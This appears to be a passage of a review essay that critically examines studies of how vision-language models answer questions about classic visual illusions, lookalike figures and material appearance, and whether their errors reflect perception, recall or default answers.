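Haiku's even scores are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' view that it relies on the picture more than on memory. Haiku may still have detected some of the real differences. It contradicted itself on 31 per cent of pairs, and it would have averaged only about 34 per cent if it had ignored the targets and contradicted itself equally often on every kind of picture.

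### Three readings of R

The researchers interpret an *R* well above 1 as memory overriding vision, an *R* near 1 as competition between the two, and an *R* below 1 as poor visual processing. They class GPT-5 as a case of override, Opus 4.1 as competition and most of the Qwen models as visually limited.

A simpler explanation for an *R* of 1 is that the inducers could be extra shapes that make every comparison harder, which requires no memory of the illusion. Opus lost 40.4 points between equal and different targets with the inducers present and 39.8 without them, so the inducers added almost nothing to the drop. They lowered its accuracy by about 21 points whether the targets were equal or different.

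*R* also does not reflect the direction of the change. According to the supplement to *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, the older GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83 per cent on illusions of size and 66.94 per cent on their lookalikes. Its accuracy rose while GPT-5's fell, but both models have an *R* above 1 (GPT-4o-mini's is 1.15). The researchers attribute GPT-4o-mini's scores to weak memory of the illusions, although an *R* above 1 is supposed to indicate the opposite.

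Averages over many figures hide differences between them. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all the illusions and 94 per cent of the real-difference checks right, but only 1 per cent of the lookalikes. Its *R* for that figure is about 16, compared with 8 for Opus and 2 for GPT-5, although its overall *R* is only 1.01, the same as Opus's. Each figure has few images, apparently 11 illusions and 110 lookalikes, but the 93-point gap between the real-difference checks and the lookalikes is too large to be chance. The label "competition" describes Sonnet's results on this figure poorly, and the labels probably depend on the mix of figures as much as on the model.

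### A default of "equal" as a rival explanation

A model that always called the targets equal would show the same drop with and without the inducers, so its *R* would be 1. GPT-5 detected about half of the real differences when the inducers were absent, so it does not always call the targets equal. On the Ebbinghaus figure, it detected 83 per cent of the differences between plain circles but none when the surrounding circles were present, so something about the surrounding circles changed its answers.

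The inducers could have had this effect without reminding GPT-5 of a known illusion. They could have made it less sure of its answer, and a model may answer "equal" whenever it is unsure. GPT-5 was probably often unsure already, since it missed nearly half of the real differences in the pictures without inducers. On 25 of the 27 figures, it would give the same answer whether it was recalling an illusion or defaulting to "equal". A further test could surround the targets with equally distracting shapes that belong to no known illusion, where GPT-5 would still answer "equal" only if it was defaulting.

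Some evidence of such a default comes from outside illusions. Vo and colleagues showed five models a normal animal beside a copy with an extra leg and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" for only 11.76 per cent of the pairs. That result is not conclusive either, because a model's answer might reflect training data in which both animals have four legs.

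The scoring treats a low score on the illusions only as failure, but it could also mean that the inducers distort a model's judgement as they distort people's. People who see the Ebbinghaus illusion say that the equal circles look different. Two models' results for size are consistent with such a distortion. Haiku 4.5 called equal targets equal in 91 per cent of the no-illusion controls but only 26 per cent of the illusions, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94 and 20 per cent.

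They would also fall if the model mistook the inducers for part of the targets, for example by comparing Müller-Lyer figures with the fins included. VI-Probe cannot distinguish these cases because its questions never ask which target is larger. Watanabe's tests with reversed inducers do require the model to give a direction.

### Larger changes and human thresholds

The ten steps should show how large a difference must be before a model stops calling the targets equal. The VI-Probe researchers report that GPT-5's accuracy on the real-difference checks fell from about 70 to 25 per cent as the change grew stronger, even though larger differences should be easier to detect without inducers. Its accuracy on the lookalikes stayed between 0 and 5 per cent, which they interpret as complete override by memory.

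The paper does not define strength in physical units, such as the percentage by which one line is longer than the other, so the fall is hard to explain. The fall would make sense if higher numbers stood for smaller differences, but the paper describes higher numbers as stronger changes.

Their descriptions of the curves also conflict. They say the gap between GPT-5's two curves stays at 62 points, but one curve falls from 70 to 25 per cent while the other is nearly flat, so the gap must narrow. They give Opus's accuracy on the strongest lookalikes as about 40 per cent in one passage and 18 per cent in another. The scores averaged over all ten steps are safer evidence than the curves, though the difficulty of those steps is also unclear.

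The researchers collected human judgements on some of the pictures and identified the strength at which people noticed the change about 95 per cent of the time. Most models failed on the lookalikes below this threshold, and many still failed above it. Only the failures above it are clear evidence against the models, because people also miss some of the weaker changes.

### Inducers without targets

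For the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, the researchers also removed the targets and left the inducers. They showed the models fins without the lines between them, or rings of circles with nothing in the middle, and asked the usual questions. Nine of the 15 models answered for every picture that the missing Müller-Lyer lines were equal. The researchers call this pure hallucination driven by memory.

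The Müller-Lyer pictures are weak evidence for that. The question asks whether "the two black lines" are of equal length, but the fins are also short black lines of similar length, and the gaps between them are equal. A model that answers "equal" could be correctly describing the fins or the gaps.

GPT-5-Nano's scores suggest that this happened. It called the lines equal in 45 per cent of the complete illusions, 18 per cent of the no-illusion controls and all of the pictures without lines. If it had been recalling the illusion, it should have answered "equal" at least as often for the complete figure as for the pictures without lines.

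The Ebbinghaus pictures are a better test because the question is about two orange circles and the surrounding circles are not orange. When the orange circles were missing, only GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini called them equal every time. The two Gemini models did so in 18 per cent of the pictures, and the others never did.

A score of zero does not mean that a model noticed the orange circles were missing. The instructions required a final answer of 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", so a model could not answer that there were no orange circles. It could answer "no" to both questions, which is reasonable but counts as a contradiction, or consistently call the missing circles different.

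GPT-5's answers fit recall well, especially since it usually detected real differences between plain circles. But they would also fit GPT-5 answering "equal" by default when there is nothing to compare. Asking the same question about a blank page or orange squares would show how much the rings contributed to its answers.

### An instruction to ignore prior knowledge

If memory overrides vision, telling a model to set its knowledge aside might let it use what it sees. VI-Probe tested this on the figures that involve size by adding an instruction that began "Base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception of the image". The instruction told the model to disregard what it knew and to weigh the evidence for "equal" and "not equal" in turn.

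| GPT-5, percentage correct | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 98.35 | 14.05 |
| Lookalike | 1.98 | 65.95 |
| No-illusion control | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Real-difference check | 59.92 | 65.37 |

The researchers infer that GPT-5 switched from memory to visual analysis and could see the differences all along. But accurate visual analysis would also have shown that the targets in the illusions were equal, and GPT-5 now got most of the illusions wrong. Its average accuracy across illusions and lookalikes fell from 50 to 40 per cent. GPT-5 could have made most of its improvement on lookalikes by answering "different" more often, regardless of whether the targets differed.

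GPT-5 switched to "different" only when the inducers were present, and it still labelled the targets equal in every no-illusion control. Several explanations are possible. The inducers may distort GPT-5's visual processing, and the instruction may have led it to report the result. It may instead have recalled how the figures are supposed to look, since "direct visual perception" can mean appearance rather than measured length. Or it may have recognised an illusion and treated the instruction to ignore its knowledge as a reason to reverse its usual answer.

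An intervention that improves measurement should raise the combined score for equal and different targets, while one that only shifts answers raises one score and lowers the other. The same instruction had both effects on Qwen3-VL-32B. Without inducers, the model's measurement improved: its accuracy on real differences rose from 16 to 56 per cent, and it still got every equal pair right. With inducers, its answers shifted, and it gained 21 points on the lookalikes but lost 29 on the illusions.

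The researchers also drew alignment marks or measuring grids over the pictures, which should help with both equal and different targets. Averaged over the 15 models, accuracy rose by about 6 points on the illusions and fell by about 5 on the lookalikes, so the marks and grids mostly made the models answer "equal" more often.

### The same trade-off in an earlier study

Vo and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2025. The models' chance-level average on the illusions and their altered copies, which reverse the correct answer, concealed large differences between them:

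| Percentage correct | Original illusions | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 5 |
| o3 | 92 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 90 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 66 |

Each yes-or-no question was scored separately, so contradictory answers do not complicate the scores. If the alteration had no effect on a model's answers, its two scores would add up to 100. Four of the five pairs of scores add up to between 97 and 103, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pair adds up to 109. The alterations therefore hardly affected the answers, and the models differed mainly in which answer they gave more often.

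The study did not also ask each question in its opposite form, so a bias toward answering "yes" could have contributed to the results wherever "yes" is the familiar answer, as it is for the Ebbinghaus figure. VI-Probe's paired questions remove that possibility.

In a further experiment on animals' legs, Vo and colleagues looked for the point at which the information is lost. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM. The classifier distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95 per cent of the time. The complete VLM was right only 50 per cent of the time, because it answered "4" for almost every animal. The encoder's output contained information about the extra leg, but this information did not affect the VLM's answer.

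Prior knowledge explains only part of that failure. When the researchers replaced the legs with four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number, the classifier reached 99 per cent and the VLM only 66 per cent. The VLM used the encoder's information poorly even when there was no familiar answer.

Seventy-eight people also took a version of the leg-counting test. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds gave the correct number for 50 per cent of the altered animals and the normal number for 34 per cent. With two seconds, the figures were 94 and 5 per cent, so people also rely on what they expect when they have little time to look.

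### Attempts to correct the answers

Vo and colleagues' instructions to look carefully helped models very little. Telling them to answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy across all the altered subjects from 17.05 to 18.92 per cent, and asking them to double-check raised it to 19.75 per cent.

Stronger hints changed the answers more than they improved the counting. In one test, o4-mini was given images of a normal animal and a five-legged one, both with labels described as verified, and a warning that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the normal number in 13 per cent of its answers, down from 97 per cent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8 per cent.

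GPT-4.1 improved from 10 to 61 per cent with the same hints. But every animal in the test had an extra leg, so a model could do well by adding one to the usual number. Giving the same hints before pictures of normal animals would show whether GPT-4.1 was counting.

Having a model mark each item it counts seems to make its count more accurate. Molmo-72B, a model trained to point at objects, answered correctly for 49 per cent of the altered animals overall and 90 per cent when it pointed to the legs. The improvement did not extend to illusions, where the model scored 56 per cent on yes-or-no questions, little better than guessing.

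Processing the image can also help. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied pictures with letters, digits or Chinese characters hidden in a scene or a texture. People can find these by squinting or stepping back. To imitate this, the researchers removed fine detail and shrank the picture, then gave the model three processed copies along with the original. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 13 to 84 per cent. Prompting models to imagine such adjustments had almost no effect.

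A change in the model's default answer cannot explain that gain, because the model had to name the particular characters in each picture. But these pictures have no targets that people misjudge, and no textbook answer to recall. The result shows that some failures come from the form in which a model receives a picture. It does not show whether the same processing would help with the Müller-Lyer figure, whose fins would survive a moderate blur.

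For the 2026 DataCV challenge, Zha and colleagues built a system that deals directly with classic illusions, and it finished second. The challenge averages accuracy on originals and altered copies, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. Theirs scored 98.57 per cent on the originals and 82.38 per cent on the altered copies, so its answers depended on the real differences, unlike those of most models in the VI-Probe tests.

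The software did much of the measuring before the model received the picture. To compare two circles, it isolated them, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other. Circles of different sizes left a visible ring, so the model only had to report whether there was one. For the Poggendorff figure, in which a bar hides the middle of a slanting line, the software calculated the line's path and drew it across the bar.

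For the Müller-Lyer figure, the final system left the image unchanged and relied on a prompt that named the illusion and told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". Such a prompt raises the threshold for answering "not equal" without making the comparison more precise. It helps the model answer correctly on the originals, but it works on altered copies only if their differences are large. Separate scores for small and large differences in line length would show whether the model had measured the lines or had only become less likely to call them unequal.

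## Reversed inducers, false statements and questions about appearance

The questions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* could not show which way a model misjudged the targets. Watanabe, who led the 2018 study of PredNet, asked two newer VLMs which target looked larger, then reversed the inducers to see whether the answer reversed too.

Watanabe tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Each ran with and without *thinking*, which lets the model reason before it answers. Watanabe collected 460,800 one-word answers in October 2026.

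### Three versions and eight prompts

A program drew each of the 25 illusions in three versions: the illusion, a reversed-inducer image and a no-illusion control. It made four drawings of each version, varying the colour, size, line width and position, for a total of 300. Because the drawings were new, none of them could have been in a model's training data, but a model could still recognise the type of figure.

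For 13 figures, the model chose between two sides, such as the top and bottom lines, or answered "same". Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side. The other 12 figures had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle.

Each picture came with eight kinds of prompt. For the Müller-Lyer figure they were:

| Prompt | Information given | Question |
|---|---|---|
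| False fact | one line, named, is slightly longer | which looks longer? |
| Neutral | none | which looks longer? |
| Warning | appearances can mislead | which looks longer? |
| Physical fact | none | which is actually longer? |
| Illusion | this is an illusion | which looks longer? |
| Kind | this is an illusion of length | which looks longer? |
| Name | this is the Müller-Lyer illusion | which looks longer? |
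| Truth | the lines are equal | which looks longer? |

### Two measures

The simplest measure is the percentage of illusory answers, but a default answer can inflate it. Watanabe therefore used two others. For the figures with two sides, *D* is the share of side answers that follow the inducers:

*D* = illusory side / (illusory side + other side)

The counts include answers to both the illusion and the reversed-inducer image, but leave out answers of "same". The table shows invented results for three models, each tested on 100 illusions and 100 reversed-inducer images.

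| Invented model | Illusory side | Other side | "Same" | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "top" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Usually follows the inducers | 150 | 30 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Nearly always answers "same" | 10 | 0 | 190 | 1.00 |

The model that always answers "top" gives the illusory answer to all 100 illusions and to none of the reversed images, so its *D* is 0.5. The last model has a perfect *D* based on only ten answers. For this reason, Watanabe counted an effect as established only if at least 10 per cent of the answers named a side.

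For the yes-or-no figures, where reversal does not change the expected answer, the *stimulus effect* compares the illusions with the controls:

stimulus effect = share of illusory answers on illusion images − share on controls

A model that reports a triangle in 90 per cent of the illusions and 10 per cent of the controls has a stimulus effect of 0.8. A model that always reports a triangle has an effect of 0.

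### The physical fact

The models gave almost no illusory answers when Watanabe asked what was physically true. The illusory answers returned when the question was about how the image looked, even after the prompt had stated the truth.

| | Haiku | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory answers, physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusory answers, truth stated | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
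| *D*, neutral question | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| *D*, truth stated | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Figures with an effect, truth stated | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Real 10% differences detected | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The models could have produced the low percentages in the first row without measuring the targets, either by recalling the textbook fact or by answering "same" by default.

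The real-difference checks show that three of the four settings could detect a difference of 10 per cent, but the checks used control images, which had no inducers. The study had no lookalikes, though several models from 2025 failed on the lookalikes in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* So Sonnet 5.5 might have compared the lines in the illusions correctly, or it might have recalled that such lines are equal.

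Wang and Wang let Gemini Flash models draw on pictures of the Hering illusion, in which straight lines look bowed. Some of the pictures contained lines that really were curved. The models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, and the resulting picture clearly showed the other line bending away from it, but they often still answered that the line was straight. This observation comes from reading transcripts, with no count of how often it happened, and concerns another company's models. It does show that a model can have good visual evidence available and still give the textbook answer.

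### How the picture looks

The models gave about as many illusory answers when the prompt identified the figure as an illusion or gave its type or name. Only the warning reduced illusory answers to questions about appearance, most of all when thinking was enabled. The warning may have led the models to treat these as questions about fact.

The prompt that stated the truth ended with the "Even so" question, which invites a model to name a side. That helps explain why Haiku without thinking gave the illusory answer 71 per cent of the time with a *D* of only 0.55. On the two-sided figures, it often named a side, but on average the inducers hardly affected which.

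For Sonnet with thinking, *D* averaged 0.85 across the 13 figures, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 0.96. It was at least 0.98 for eight of them, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker-shadow figures. For the Ponzo, Jastrow and vertical-horizontal figures it was between 0.46 and 0.50, so the side answers for these three did not follow the inducers.

A *D* of about 0.5 can also come from recall. Textbooks usually draw the Ponzo figure with its converging lines meeting at the top, which makes the upper of the two equal lines look longer. A model that remembered only that the upper line looks longer would give the same answer for the reversed figure. The published averages do not show whether Sonnet did this, but other researchers can check because Watanabe has released every answer.

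The drawings could also be at fault, because Watanabe did not test them on people and took the expected answers from earlier research on each illusion. A new drawing may not fool people, as happened with Shinozaki and colleagues' Ponzo figure, so a model that reports no difference in it may be giving the same answer people would. Watanabe also notes that the expected answer for the reversed vertical-horizontal figure is uncertain.

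Some results were strongly opposite to the effect in people. In the colour-contrast figure, after the prompt had stated the truth, Haiku without thinking chose the wrong side in 99 per cent of the answers that named a side. A model that ignored the inducers would have been wrong about half the time, so the surrounding colours did affect Haiku's answers.

Thinking helped Haiku much more than Sonnet. When thinking was allowed, Sonnet could still answer without it, and it thought in only 31 per cent of those calls. On the neutral question, *D* was 0.93 for the calls in which it thought and 0.88 for the rest. The two sets of calls may have involved different figures, so thinking may not have caused that gap.

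### Illusory answers to the controls

The results for the yes-or-no figures were much weaker. Sonnet with thinking had an average stimulus effect of 0.33 (interval 0.08 to 0.57) after the prompt stated the truth. It did well on some figures, such as the Hering illusion, where the effect was 0.89. On four others, there was no sign that its answer depended on the illusion.

| Figure | Control image | Illusory answer to the control |
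|---|---|---|
| Fraser spiral | circles without the twisted pattern that makes them look like a spiral | "it is a spiral" |
| Kanizsa triangle | cut-out disks facing outwards | "there is a triangle" |
| Pinna-Brelstaff rings | rings without the light and dark edges that produce apparent motion | "it moves" |
| Ouchi pattern | centre and surround with bars in the same direction | "it moves" |

In every setting, the models gave these answers to at least 90 per cent of the controls for the Kanizsa triangle and at least 94 per cent of those for the other three. In a check before the main run, the illusion and its "typical" answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied. This is direct evidence of recall and fits Ullman's finding that models report illusions in pictures that contain none.

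Even when the stimulus effect is zero, the illusion images may have affected the models in some way. A model that reports motion in every control cannot report it more often in the illusions. A question with finer answers, such as a rating out of ten for how strongly the picture seems to move, might reveal a difference.

On the Kanizsa triangle, Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the controls than in the illusions. With thinking, its stimulus effect on the neutral question was −0.45. The calculation combines the ordinary figure with its second form, so the result may come from only one of them. Either way, a model that saw the illusory edges as people do should have reported a triangle more often in the illusions.

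### The split on Rotating Snakes

For Rotating Snakes, the models chose between two directions of rotation or answered that the picture was still. The controls had a symmetric order of segments, which looks still to people, but the models reported rotation in 92 to 100 per cent of them.

That alone suggests recall. But when asked the neutral question about the illusion and its reversed version, Sonnet with thinking named the direction predicted by the segment order in 99 per cent of its side answers. Haiku did so in only 50 to 53 per cent, because it chose one direction regardless of the order.

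Sonnet's two results are compatible if different information determined whether it reported motion and which direction it named. The rings and repeated segments look like the famous figure, so Sonnet could report rotation without examining the order, but it had to use the order to name the direction. With the symmetric control, which has no predicted direction, Sonnet could still report rotation because it recognized the figure, but its choice of direction would have to come from something else.

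Kitaoka has published the rule that links the order to the direction, so a model could read the order and apply the rule without seeing motion. Step-by-step reasoning was not essential for Sonnet, whose *D* without thinking was only 0.61 on the neutral question but reached 0.94 when the prompt stated that the picture was still.

### A false statement

To test whether the models simply accept what a prompt states, Watanabe gave them a false statement. For an illusion in which the top line should look longer, he told the models that the bottom line was slightly longer and then asked which one looked longer. Of the answers on the illusion images that picked a side, 81 to 87 per cent picked the illusory side, contradicting the statement.

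In the controls with two equal lines and no fins, the prompt stated that one line, chosen at random, was longer. Sonnet contradicted this statement in only 16 per cent of its side answers, with or without thinking. If it had treated the statement the same way on the illusions, its *D* would have been about 0.16. The inducers therefore had a large effect on its answers.

Haiku without thinking contradicted the statement in 69 per cent of the control answers that named a side. Watanabe suggests that it treated "even so" as a cue to give the other answer. The false statement always favoured the side opposite the illusion, so a model that simply contradicts it names the illusory side, even when the inducers are reversed. Contradicting the statement could therefore account for much of Haiku's apparent resistance. Although *D* cancels a preference for "top", it cannot do the same for a preference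 for whichever side the prompt did not mention.

### A rule learned from descriptions

A high *D* shows that the inducers affected the answer, but not that they changed how long the lines looked to the model. The model may have learned a rule such as "the line with outward-pointing fins looks longer". It could apply this rule to a new drawing by finding the fins and seeing which way they point, without comparing the lines.

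Such a rule would produce all the main results on the Müller-Lyer figure. Reversing the fins changes which line the rule selects, so *D* would be 1. The plain lines of the real-difference check have no fins, so the model could compare them. When asked for the physical fact, it could answer that the lines are equal, which textbooks also say. It could also have learned that people still see the illusion after measuring the lines, and so repeat its answer even after the prompt states the truth.

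Watanabe acknowledges that the gap between the answers about fact and appearance resembles the cognitive impenetrability of human illusions, but that the models may equally have learned how people describe these figures. When Sonnet names a line, it may be reporting its own comparison or predicting what a person would say, and the one-word format left no room to explain which.

Wang and Wang argue that models are unlikely to have inherited human illusions from human text. They think the cause is an imbalance in the training data, where nearly every picture that looks like a famous illusion is a real one. One of their reasons is that people can be fooled in either direction, depending on the picture, while the models they tested always erred towards saying the illusion held. But their yes-or-no questions, like VI-Probe's, could not show the direction of a model's error. When Watanabe asked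 for a direction, Sonnet's answers reversed with the inducers, so this argument against human-like errors is weaker than it seems. The imbalance could still explain how a model learned the rule.

In a better test, the lines would have fins and also differ in length, and the question would be which one looks longer. If the fins shift the model's comparison by 15 per cent in favour of one line, making the other 15 per cent longer should cancel the effect, and blunter fins should need a smaller correction. A model that applies a simple rule would keep choosing the line with outward-pointing fins, whatever their angle, until the real difference in length became obvious. Watanabe's drawing program can already vary the length and angle of the fins.

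### A figure that models could not name

Another way to rule out a learned rule is to use an illusion that few people have described. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) tested one such figure on people and on models from several developers. A circle in the lower left corner contains a short line that rises at 23.5 degrees. A column of 11 dots runs down the right edge. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot, but most people choose a lower one.

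The researchers asked four models to name the figure, and none did in 80 attempts, although Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures every time. They then asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. The illusion index averages the two errors, so it is 0 for someone who chooses the top dot both times and 10 for someone who chooses the bottom dot both times.

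| | Answer from the top | Answer from the bottom | Illusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that all five models share the human bias. But the correct dot is at the end of the column, so every possible error is in the direction of the human bias. A model that chose dots at random would average 5 on the index, and so would one that always answered "the fifth".

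The two ways of counting help to detect such a default. The fifth dot from the top is the seventh from the bottom, so a model that picks the same dot both times should give numbers that add up to 12. Sonnet 4.6 answered about "fourth" from either end, and the two Qwen models answered about "fifth". These answers look more like a default number than a judgement about the line. Gemini's numbers add up to 12 on average, and GPT-5.5's come fairly close, but both models chose dots well below the ones people chose.

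The researchers acknowledge that they used only one picture and recommend new ones in which the correct dot is in the middle. The models could then err in either direction. Varying the angle would also show whether the models use the line at all.

They examined the internals of Qwen2.5-VL-32B to find the source of its error. From the image encoder's output for 68 similar pictures, a simple readout could recover the angle of the line to within about 2 degrees on average, and the correct dot to within less than one position. The model's answers were off by four to six positions. As with the five-legged animals in Vo and colleagues' study, the encoder's output contained information that was not reflected in the model's answers.

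Watanabe and colleagues next started the model's reply with "The line would hit the" and estimated which digit was most probable at each layer of the language model. The correct digit, 1, led in the middle layers, around 35 to 45 of 64. By the last layer, 5 had a probability of 29 per cent and 1 had 4 per cent. The researchers conclude that late layers overwrite a correct answer with a human-like one.

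Using a single picture weakens this conclusion too. The middle layers also favoured 1 when the reply began "The topmost dot is the", which requires no judgement about the line. They did not favour 1 after "The number five is the", so they do not favour it in every context, but they may usually favour it when the question is about a dot's position. If the middle layers compute where the line leads, they should favour 7 when the line is aimed at the seventh dot.

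Most prompts had little effect on the answers. With no added information, Qwen's average answer was position 5.45 from the top, compared with 5.35 when the prompt named the illusion and 5.20 when it told the model to ignore prior knowledge. The 390 unrelated introductions, such as telling the model that it was a sniper or an octopus, did not bring the average closer to the correct dot either. A hint about the answer moved the average to 4.20, but only stating the correct answer brought it near the top dot, at 1.35. These results are consistent with a persistent perceptual bias, but also with the model answering "fifth" by default.

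In the study of 25 figures, by contrast, models still gave illusory answers when told the truth. The results are compatible because the questions differed. Asking which dot the line would hit is a factual question, so the statement gave the models the answer. The study of 25 figures asked about appearance, such as which line looks longer, and knowing that the lines are equal does not answer that.

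### Misjudged materials

People also misjudge ordinary objects that aren't textbook illusions. The same material can look shinier on one object than on another because the objects differ in shape or lighting. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) compared 420 people with 12 VLMs on computer-generated pictures of such objects. In the simplest task, the observer saw a reference object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. The two choices differed from the reference in shape or lighting.

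| Percentage correct | Overall | Lighting changed | Shape changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0 | 79.9 | 74.1 |

Qwen3.8, the best model at this task, was nearly as accurate as people overall, but it did better than people when the lighting changed and worse when the shape changed. Pictures that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the model (correlation 0.51). Recall of a famous figure cannot explain that agreement, but it may arise partly because some pairs of materials look more alike than others, which would make them harder for almost any method of comparing pictures. Running a simple measure of image similarity on the same trials would show how much of the agreement comes from that.

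In another task, which had no correct answer, Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues asked which of two objects appeared glossier, even when both might be made of the same material. The best models' judgments followed the same pattern as people's when the lighting changed, but the models differed from people in their sensitivity to changes in the scene. A model could have learned from captions that bright highlights usually mean a glossy surface, but that would be a general rule about how surfaces look rather than a remembered fact about a famous illusion.
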